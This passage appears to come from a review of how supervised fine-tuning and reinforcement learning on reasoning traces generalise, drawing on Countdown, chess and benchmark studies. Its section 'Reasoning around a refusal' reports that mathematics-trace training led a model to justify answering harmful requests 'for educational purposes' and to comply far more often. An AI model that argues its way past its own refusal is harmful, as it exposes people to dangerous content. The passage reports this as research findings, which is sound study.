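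A second experiment, from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B, and the model's HaluEval score rose from 54.7 to 76.0 after one pass through the data. Their prompts and scoring setup differed from Huan's. The same may be true of CoQA, which expects short answers about a passage, but Ren and colleagues did not test it.

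Without CoQA and HaluEval, the non-reasoning index falls from 29 to 3 for RL and rises from −41 to −26 for SFT with traces. This narrows Huan and colleagues' finding to the claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics left non-reasoning abilities roughly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

At least part of that damage is probably real, since Ren and colleagues' IFEval score also fell after one epoch, from 64.2 to 54.3, even though they removed the trace before scoring. But the trace may not have caused the larger fall in Huan's experiment, where the supervised model without traces did just as badly on IFEval as the one with them.

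### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues suggest that RL transfers better because it changes the model less. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model's next-token probabilities and the base model's. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.283 for supervised training without traces and 0.019 for RL. The RL run had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so the small change came from the training itself, which uses text the model generates.

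In one open-ended example, Huan and colleagues asked both models for a resignation email to a boss. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's response had changed rank among the base model's preferred next tokens, compared with 158 in the supervised model's response. The supervised model's changed tokens included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Supervised training on mathematics therefore made the model appear to deliberate over an ordinary writing request, which they call overthinking. RL on the same problems did not have this effect. This is only one prompt, but the result is consistent with the supervised model's poor IFEval score.

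Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the same difference inside the models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same dataset with supervised training and, separately, with RL. The base model scored 78.5 on SciQ, a test of science questions. The score was 51.8 after supervised training and 89.5 after RL.

They then trained a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal activity of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature $k$ has a weight vector $W_k$ for each model, and the ratio

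$$\text{NRN}_k=\frac{\lVert W_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert W_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

shows which model a feature belongs to. A value of 0.5 means that both use it equally, and a value near 1 means that only the tuned model does. Most features lay near 0.5 for both methods. Supervised training produced many above 0.8, and also some near 0, which the tuned model had all but abandoned. RL produced few at either extreme. The most distinctive supervised features also appeared early and stayed, while those of the RL model kept changing until late in training.

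Shi and colleagues next examined the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and found 50 features that were more active in the RL model on all five general tests. Switching these features off made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Turning them up in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the base model already had the knowledge but lacked the signal to use it.

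That conclusion is plausible, but the intervention is weaker evidence for it than it appears. On these questions the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so almost any disturbance would push the scores in the observed directions. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more these features change the scores than other features would. All five tests also involve choosing or giving short factual answers, so the shared features may partly concern how to answer such tests. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1 on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options, and RL raised its score to 50.5. Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6 on the same test and gained nothing from RL.

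The larger limitation is the length of training. Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints a fifth of an epoch apart, which suggests they trained for a single epoch. Huan and colleagues trained for one and a half epochs, and Ren and colleagues trained for eight.

### The dip and the recovery

Ren and colleagues took 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct trace from Qwen3-32B, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on them for 640 steps, or eight epochs. After the first epoch, the results were much like Huan's: AIME24 had risen from 14.7 to 44.3, programming and science had improved only a little, and instruction following had got worse. The pattern reversed with more training. By the end of the eighth epoch, AIME24 had reached 66.0, LiveCodeBench had risen from 37.5 to 55.1, and IFEval had recovered to 68.9, above its starting value of 64.2.

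The scores dipped early in training before rising. At step 20, a quarter of the way through the first epoch, LiveCodeBench had fallen to 14.8 and IFEval to 36.1, while responses to MATH500 problems had grown from 1,100 tokens to 22,900, against a limit of 32,768. The responses later shrank to 5,300 tokens as accuracy rose to 95.1%. Three runs with different random seeds showed the same dip, as did runs with traces from DeepSeek-R1 or with programming problems instead of mathematics.

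The model seems to learn the style of long reasoning well before it learns to reason. The training text often uses phrases such as "wait" and keeps going at length, and both habits are easy to copy. Learning when a doubt is justified, or when to stop, is much harder. On GPQA-Diamond, wrong answers at step 40 contained 26 backtracking phrases per thousand tokens, and correct ones contained 15. By step 640 both rates were below 10. In one geometry problem, the step-40 model derived an unmanageable equation, noted several times that it was stuck, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. The final model made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, caught it by solving the problem a second way, and went back and corrected the faulty step.

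Training for more epochs increases both the number of training steps and the repetition of each example. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 640 and the batch size at 32, then trained one model on about 20,000 examples once each and another on about 2,500 examples eight times each. The model trained on repeated examples scored 61.7 on AIME24, against 48.0 for the other, and 59.9 against 46.8 on science questions. Models apparently need several passes over long traces to learn from them, which may also be why sets as small as s1 and LIMO could work. Variety still helped, since with eight epochs in both cases, 20,000 examples in larger batches did better than 2,500.

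This has a limit. When the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model, was twice the usual value and was not reduced over sixteen epochs, the AIME24 score fell to 37.0 and responses grew longer again. Yu and colleagues also cite work by Jin and colleagues in which performance outside the training domain improved and then declined, the reverse of Ren's curve, though the difference in tasks may explain this. If RL will follow, the best point to stop supervised training may be earlier, since other studies in Yu and colleagues' survey found that early supervised checkpoints made better starting points.

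### Why small models keep the form and miss the substance

The recovery depended on model size. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same traces with the same settings. AIME24 scores rose by 51 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, 36 for the 8-billion one and 20 for the 4-billion one, but fell from 5.7 to 5.0 for the 1.7-billion one. This smallest model never left the long-winded phase, and its MATH500 responses still averaged 16,800 tokens at the end. On a number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit.

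The same thing happened on an open-ended prompt about learning badminton. The small model restarted its explanation repeatedly, drifted from the rules to equipment and playing surfaces, and used scoring terms from tennis. The 14-billion-parameter model explained the aim, the scoring and the basic strokes in order, with one minor error.

To find out what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared how well the two models predicted a sample of eleven long training traces. The larger model's biggest advantages were on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model could follow the calculations fairly well but was poor at predicting where the teacher would change course. This helps explain its looping, since it had learned the phrases for checking but had learned little about when to use them.

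InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters but was weaker at mathematics before training, and it reached only 16.7 on AIME24 after the same training, so size alone does not determine the score.

### The same solutions without the traces

Ren and colleagues also varied the training data. They made a second set by removing the reasoning traces from the mathematics set, keeping the questions and step-by-step final solutions. A third set replaced Qwen3-32B's solutions with human-written ones, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps. A fourth set replaced the mathematics problems with traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

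They also tested each model on AlpacaEval, the only broad measure of open-ended answers in either main study. They removed the trace from each response and used a reward model to score the answer, instead of computing the usual win rate. The figures below are average scores on a scale with no natural zero.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward | Tokens per AlpacaEval response |
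|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 495 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 1.42 | 3,300 |
| Mathematics, traces removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 | 639 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 | 570 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 | 1.36 | 1,700 |

Training without the traces lowered the contest mathematics score from 66.0 to 17.0, removing almost all of the gain, but raised the score for open-ended answers from 1.42 to 2.11. The model trained on traces deliberated at length on chat prompts, writing nearly seven times as many tokens as the base model, and its answers were better. That improvement can't be attributed to the traces, because training on the same solutions without them produced even better answers at a fifth of the length. Longer and better answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has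 acquired extended open-ended reasoning.

Two other reward models also gave higher scores to the answers of the model without traces. The main reward model did so at every size of Qwen3 tested, although the gap narrowed from 2.89 at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.38, 0.93 and finally 0.69 at 14 billion. The traces seem to harm larger models less, but it is unclear from these scores whether they would help a much larger one.

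Since the traces did not cause the improvement, it probably came from the way Qwen3-32B writes its solutions. Human solutions to the same questions, also without traces, left the model at −0.45, which is 2.56 lower than Qwen3-32B's solutions without traces. This difference is far larger than the effect of including traces. Qwen3-32B is a chat model, and its solutions are orderly and complete, so a base model that copies them probably learns how to write a proper reply on any subject. It learns this quickly, since training without traces had already brought the AlpacaEval score to 1.97 after 40 steps, or half an epoch. Countdown, an arithmetic game, contains almost nothing of use for answering chat questions, yet training on Qwen3-32B's solutions to it raised the score to 1.36, about as much as the mathematics traces did.

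It is harder to explain why the traces interfered. The model trained on them may have learned too little from the final solutions, which were probably less than a fifth of its training text, because supervised fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. But it was trained on every solution eight times, which should be plenty for a style that takes half an epoch to learn. Learning to deliberate on mathematics may also have made the model worse at giving advice or explanations. Or the reward models may have scored the other model's answers higher for their length or layout, since Ren and colleagues did not control for length. Testing the trace-trained model on the same prompts with its trace suppressed would help to separate these explanations.

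These results don't show that traces are useless for open-ended answers, because the model had only seen traces for maths problems. R²-Write instead uses supervised traces written for writing tasks. The subject of the traces may also matter. When trained on traces for programming problems, the model scored 1.76 on AlpacaEval and 73.7 on IFEval, though a different teacher model had written those traces.

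On problems with checkable answers, the reasoning itself seems to transfer. Training on traces from the number game Countdown nearly tripled Qwen3-14B-Base's AIME24 score, to 41.7, although the traces contain no algebra or geometry. They demonstrate trial and error (trying a combination, seeing that it fails, backing up and trying another), which the model could apply to mathematics it already knew. InternLM2.5-20B, which knew less mathematics, went from 1.7 to 2.3. A later experiment uses the same game to test which habits a model needs before reinforcement learning can work.

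### Reasoning around a refusal

Training on the mathematics traces also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful instructions and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses. The base model fully complied with 20.0% of them, compared with 23.3% after training on mathematics without traces and 53.7% after training with traces. Both training sets had the same questions and final solutions, which had nothing to do with safety.

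The traces suggest how this happens. The base model often refused in a sentence or two. The trained model would identify a request as dangerous, justify answering it on the grounds that the information could be for educational purposes, and then supply the information with warnings. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle. Their automatic search found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of responses after training with traces and 31.0% after training without them. These percentages are less reliable than the compliance rates because the search counts telltale phrases, which are more likely to appear in longer texts.

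The deliberation made the answers worse here, which is the clearest sign in either study that a habit learned from mathematics traces can affect answers outside mathematics.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Each group beat a weak version of the other method. Huan and colleagues stopped supervised training after one and a half epochs, before most of the transfer appears on Ren's curves. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on their own problems for as many updates as their supervised run, and it reached at best 19.7 on AIME24, compared with 66.0 from supervised traces. But Huan's GRPO run had taken the same base model to 55.7. Ren and colleagues don't claim that supervised training is better in general, and they note that GRPO is sensitive to reward design and that they did not match total compute.

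The slogan is therefore wrong as a general rule. Supervised fine-tuning on long traces can generalize to programming and science, given good solutions, a capable base model and enough passes through the data, so a short run is a poor test of it. Huan's argument still holds for side effects. RL on mathematics changes the model less and does little harm elsewhere, whereas supervised training goes through a damaging phase and, in Ren's experiment, left the model less safe.

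Rewarding correct maths did little harm to open-ended answers, but it also barely improved them. Ren's two GRPO runs moved the AlpacaEval score from 0.53 to 0.68 and 0.58, and Huan's raised IFEval by less than a point. Training on a chat model's tidy solutions changed open-ended answers a good deal more.

Apart from some side experiments, both groups trained models only on mathematics. The training data in the main comparisons included no requests for advice, plans or essays, so the effects on open-ended answers were by-products of the maths training. A fair test of the two methods for open-ended reasoning would include such requests in the training data and would need a way to reward the answers.

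## The Countdown number game: reasoning habits that must exist before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally, models with different starting habits should improve by different amounts under the same reward, and changing a model's habits before training should change how much it improves. Several groups have tested this with Countdown, the number game whose traces improved Qwen3-14B-Base's contest mathematics in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Success in the game depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge, and a program can check every answer.

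### One puzzle and four habits

Suppose a model playing Countdown has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with basic arithmetic, using each number once. It might first try 25 + 3 + 4, which makes 32, then check the rules and find that 30 is unused (verification). It abandons addition alone and starts again (backtracking). It then works from the target: 32 is 8 × 4, so if the 4 comes last, the other numbers have to make 8 (backward chaining). It solves this smaller problem first (subgoal setting), finding that 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, and then multiplies by 4.

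In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) chose these four behaviours because they differ from the linear reasoning common in language models and are easy to recognise in a trace.

### The same training, different gains

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps. They used PPO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, not with the rewards of other responses. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1. Both models solved few puzzles at first. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

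The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count the four behaviours in each model's traces. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked despite having over twenty times as many parameters as Qwen. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose along with its verification and backtracking, while Llama-3.2-3B hardly developed either behaviour.

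Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of checking phrases would have fallen even though Qwen was still searching, so such counts can miss a habit the model no longer puts into words.

Reinforcement learning also changes how often models use these habits outside Countdown, though not always by much. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) classifies the steps in a model's traces on AIME 2025. The four behaviours together rose from about 11% to 17% of steps during training. Verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% and backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%, while backward chaining, nearly absent at the start, reached only 1.0%.

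### Giving Llama the habits

Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining data and much else, so the comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviours, fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of these solutions, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. They call the fine-tuning step priming. It is a warm start that teaches habits as well as a format.

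One set of traces showed all four behaviours, one showed only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other behaviour. Primed on these traces, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the traces had shown all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while backward chaining and subgoal setting faded. Those two survived when each was paired only with backtracking. Since every set included backtracking, we can't tell from this experiment whether another behaviour would have been enough without it.

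To test whether Llama only needed more room to compute, the researchers primed it with empty traces and, separately, with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real traces. In both cases, Llama finished at roughly 30–35%, about where it had finished without priming. Empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it already had.

Llama did as well when primed with traces that showed all four behaviours but ended in wrong answers as it did with correct traces. This makes sense because reinforcement learning later rewards correct answers directly, but it cannot reward a search that the model never attempts.

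Priming on Countdown could have taught tricks specific to the game, so the last intervention used general mathematical text. The researchers searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found few examples of backtracking or verification. They assembled one set of documents rich in the four behaviours and one with almost none, each of 8.3 million tokens, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after pretraining on the other. The rewriting instructions for the rich set explicitly asked for the behaviours, though, so this was closer to distilling reasoning traces than to pretraining on more ordinary web pages.

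### How much backtracking, and about what

A real solution that contains no search is a harder control to beat than placeholder tokens. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built traces with solver programs, which let them set exactly how often a trace entered a wrong branch and returned. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on these traces and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, which requires inferring the rule that transforms a row of cells.

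| Backtracks per trace | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| One | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| Two (Sudoku: five) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Three (Sudoku: ten) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

Direct, correct solutions were a poor warm start for Countdown, as were solutions with three backtracks. One backtrack worked best, including for two smaller models, one of them a Llama whose score rose from 37.6 to 63.0. Arc 1D needed no backtracks. The Sudoku results show a less clear pattern, since Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 28.9 with five backtracks but 0.0 with one or ten. Without a warm start, the reward on Sudoku stayed at 0.1, the points for format alone, because the model never found a correct solution to reinforce.

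Cai and colleagues also found that traces with wrong answers often helped, but when they attached good traces to the wrong puzzles, reinforcement learning made almost no progress. The style of searching is therefore not enough unless the search concerns the problem at hand.

### When a thought pays

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) derives a general condition for this. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The paper's "thought MDP" adds a thought state $\tau$ and thought actions, which change $\tau$ but produce no reward and leave the outside state $s$ unchanged. For a language model, $s$ is the prompt and the answer so far, and $\tau$ is the trace so far.

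Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the reward that the model can expect if it carries on with its current policy $\pi$, meaning its current way of choosing actions. A factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts reward for each step of delay. A thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is then worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$. If the model currently acts without thinking, an update switches it to the thought only if the thought beats every available action $a$:

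$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') \;>\; \max_a q_\pi(s,\tau,a) \;\ge\; v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

where $q_\pi(s,\tau,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. It follows that $v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$. The thought must already raise the expected reward under the policy that the model has before the update.

Suppose a model solves a puzzle 30% of the time when it answers at once and 50% of the time when it checks first, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. Checking then has a value of $0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.45$, which is more than 0.30, so the update makes checking more likely. If checking raised success only to 32%, its value would be 0.288 and the model would go on answering at once. Cai's runs used $\gamma = 1$, so any improvement in success would be enough to favour checking.

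The model also has to produce the thought while sampling. For tasks with a single goal, Hanna and Corrado show that thinking makes the goal easier to find when $p_c\,p_1 > p_0$, where $p_c$ is the chance of having the thought, $p_1$ the chance of success after it and $p_0$ the chance of success without it. A model that solves 5% of puzzles directly and 40% after backtracking would have to backtrack in more than one in eight attempts for backtracking to help. A plausible reading of the Countdown results is that priming with real traces made useful thoughts more frequent, while priming with placeholder tokens made the model produce thoughts that didn't improve its chance of success.

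To see whether language models meet the first condition, Hanna and Corrado had eleven models add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out. The partial sums helped every model. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 48.8% for Llama-2-7b and from 6.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But the researchers supplied the correct partial sums, so the test shows that good thoughts would improve the models' answers, but not that the models would produce such thoughts.

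A second result is that an optimal policy never thinks, because it could immediately take whatever action it would have taken after thinking. This probably doesn't apply to language models, which do limited computation per token and may be unable to immediately give an answer that they can reach in steps.

The habits need not be well developed before reinforcement learning begins. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model that searches for a path through a graph. Supervised training on shortest paths may not teach the model to return from dead ends, because those paths contain none. In reinforcement learning, the model also samples failed paths and learns from them to backtrack efficiently. So "must exist" is best taken to mean that a habit must appear in the samples often enough to earn reward. Llama might have developed the habit with more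 training, since its run lasted only 250 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

### Varied traces before reinforcement learning

If starting habits matter, a warm start that shows many ways of solving problems should give reinforcement learning more to select from. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* by drawing two equally large training sets from one pool of correct solutions. They used fixed rules to reduce each solution to a description of its steps and their order, then filled one set with solutions whose descriptions differed widely and the other with solutions whose descriptions were similar. The models trained on each set then went through the same reinforcement learning.

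On types of puzzle absent from supervised training, the varied set raised the pass@8 of OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by 16.9 points. Pass@8 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. Across all the puzzles, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 that the model trained on similar solutions missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. The varied selection still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points on average across ten mathematics benchmarks when a single model, rather than several teachers, wrote every candidate solution. This comparison is extreme, however, because the similar set came from one dense cluster of solutions. Compared with random selection and four other methods, varied selection improved the average score by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms.

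The likely mechanism goes back to GRPO's zero advantage when all the responses to a prompt get the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of a mixture of successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A model with 50% average accuracy learns nothing if it always solves half its problems and never solves the rest, because all its attempts at a given problem get the same result. If it instead solves every problem half the time, eight attempts at a problem will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy than the other model, but it produced mixed results on more of the 64 mathematics prompts (54.7% versus 46.9%). The difference is only five prompts, so it supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

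### A strategy that disappears on unfamiliar problems

A model can also acquire a good habit in training and then fail to use it. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and an output, and asked for inputs that produce that output. One function returns the differences between neighbouring digits, ignoring signs and treating the last digit as a neighbour of the first. For the output 22, the model can derive that the two digits must differ by 2, which gives inputs such as 20, 31 and 42, or it can guess whole strings and run each one through the function.

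After training with GRPO on problems that asked for two solutions, the model reached over 90% accuracy on new functions of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of its traces. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation in less than 50% of its traces. Accuracy was 6.0% on the hardest set, which used functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs. In most failures, the model kept guessing in a loop until it reached the token limit.

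The researchers then made half the training problems one-to-one functions, which have a single correct input. These were less like the test, which asked for several solutions, but the share of traces using derivation on the hardest set rose from 48.0% to 91.6%, and accuracy rose from 6.0% to 25.2%. Results on the familiar problems barely changed. Two further pairs of runs showed the same pattern. Adding more many-to-one functions did not produce this pattern, so variety in the tasks doesn't explain it.

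Guessing explains it better. Of the 100 two-digit strings, 16 satisfy the difference puzzle above, so a random guess works 16% of the time. With a one-to-one function, a random guess works 1% of the time for two digits and once in 100,000 for five. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence of derivation when the function is one-to-one.

The improved model still failed about three quarters of the hardest problems, so derivation did not guarantee a correct answer. When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-to-one problems to three quarters, the model derived even more often but was less accurate, partly because it made more mistakes while deriving.

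### Which habits would help in conversation

None of these experiments trained a model on conversation, where the useful habits may differ. A model advising a user about a job abroad has no exact target to check against and work back from, as it does in Countdown. A good adviser might instead notice missing facts, weigh one concern against another or reread a draft from the user's point of view. Gandhi and colleagues expect their principle to extend to other tasks but leave open which behaviours matter for creative writing. The R²-Write study later counts some behaviours in that domain.

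*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on other habits. The researchers primed the same two base models with either dialogues in which several characters solve Countdown puzzles or correct solutions in a single voice. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, Llama solved about 40% of puzzles when primed with the dialogues and 18% when primed with the single voice. The dialogues may work by bringing in Gandhi's four behaviours. When the researchers amplified an internal feature linked to conversational surprise in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all four became more common and Countdown accuracy doubled.

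Models primed on Countdown dialogues also learned to spot fabricated political headlines faster than unprimed models did. This extends the habit beyond arithmetic, but each headline still has a right answer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dialogue form from that of priming in general. In one of Kim's examples, which is closer to open-ended work, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence. It rejected a phrase that added an idea missing from the original, then preferred "hurled" to "cast" as more forceful. It checked its wording against the content and tone of the original, so verification and backtracking do have counterparts in writing.

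The thought-MDP condition also applies to conversation, with a reward model's score in place of a correct answer. Thinking may disappear during training if the model starts out doing it badly. For instance, if a reward model scored Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's planned answers as poorly as AlpacaEval 2's judge did, reinforcement learning would tend to remove the planning. A warm start on traces that already improve answers could prevent this, but for advice and essays someone first has to find out what such traces look like.

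## Chess models: whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or selects it

The Countdown experiments suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) needs some useful behaviour to work with, but they leave open whether it only makes that behaviour more frequent or also builds abilities that the starting model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL with verifiable rewards selects among solutions the base model can already find. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, replied that longer training widens the set of problems a model can solve. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where nobody can list everything a model might have written next. In chess, each position has a limited number of legal moves, and a program can rank them all.

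### How pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls

The dispute depends on how pass@k changes as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at A but worse at B.

| | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
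|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 3% | 11.5% | 97.6% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.8% |

The trained model is about four times as good on a single attempt, yet it will probably fail to solve B in a hundred attempts. With 1,000 attempts, it would still have a 63% chance of solving B. Whether researchers conclude that a model "cannot" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts they allow.

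Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on those problems, 821 other Omni-MATH problems, and MATH500.

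| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the held-out problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. The fall on MATH500 was four problems out of 500 and followed an initial rise, so it is weak evidence of narrowing. When the researchers compared six RL algorithms, all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the held-out problems. The narrowing in this run came mostly with continued training, the opposite of what one would expect from ProRL, though 450 steps is a short run.

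The overlap in solved problems is better evidence of selection than the averages. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL version solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, presumably because the traces contained approaches that the base model rarely or never produced.

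A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess an AIME answer, which is always a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems that the base model solved, and found at least one correct trace for five of the six problems they could judge. One trace that they print as correct is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again. It then sets up the right equation, but adds the owners up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73. The trace supports the claim that the base model could reason its way to the answer, because the method is sound, but a strict marker would not have called it correct.

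### Problems gained and problems lost

An average can hide both gains and losses on individual problems, which *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks through training. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved, so the total fell. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain why restricting updates to a set of very hard problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

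*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. Concentrating on the approach the model already favours helps on easy problems. On borderline problems, training on a limited number of samples can reinforce a wrong approach and make the right one rarer, so a single training run can produce both gains and losses.

How much RL creates reasoning rather than selects it seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions, RL mainly sharpened what the model already knew. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to tell, since some of Yue's curves crossed only at higher numbers of attempts. For the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero, however, Tang and colleagues report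 that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that RL first extends the range of problems the model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the argument that RL can create new abilities if given unfamiliar tasks and enough time. It suggests that RL is most likely to add something near the edge of what the base model can do. Small tests can't settle whether RL creates new abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive" because RL lowered a Qwen3-14B model's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, but those fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the whole drop may be one problem.

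### A language model that knows only chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided some of these difficulties by controlling their models' training from the start. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, without any ordinary language. The vocabulary had 81 tokens, and each move used four: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for events such as check.

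In pretraining, the models learned to predict moves in human games from the chess website Lichess. The researchers prepared reasoning traces for 33,000 puzzles. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several lines of play, the researchers arranged these one after another as a branching search, and a chess engine chose the best line as the answer. The researchers used these traces for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the models with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

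After fine-tuning but before RL, models trained on the answers alone had higher pass@1 than those trained on traces. For larger models, the traces gave higher pass@16, so the researchers kept them for RL. They suspect that the traces led to lower pass@1 because the answer was only a small part of each example and so carried too little weight in training. The same may have happened in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

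Shen and colleagues then ran RL from 36 starting points, covering four model sizes and different amounts of pretraining. The loss at the end of pretraining, which measures how badly a model predicts moves in new human games, turned out to predict puzzle performance after RL. The relation they fitted has the form

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - 20), \qquad f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$$

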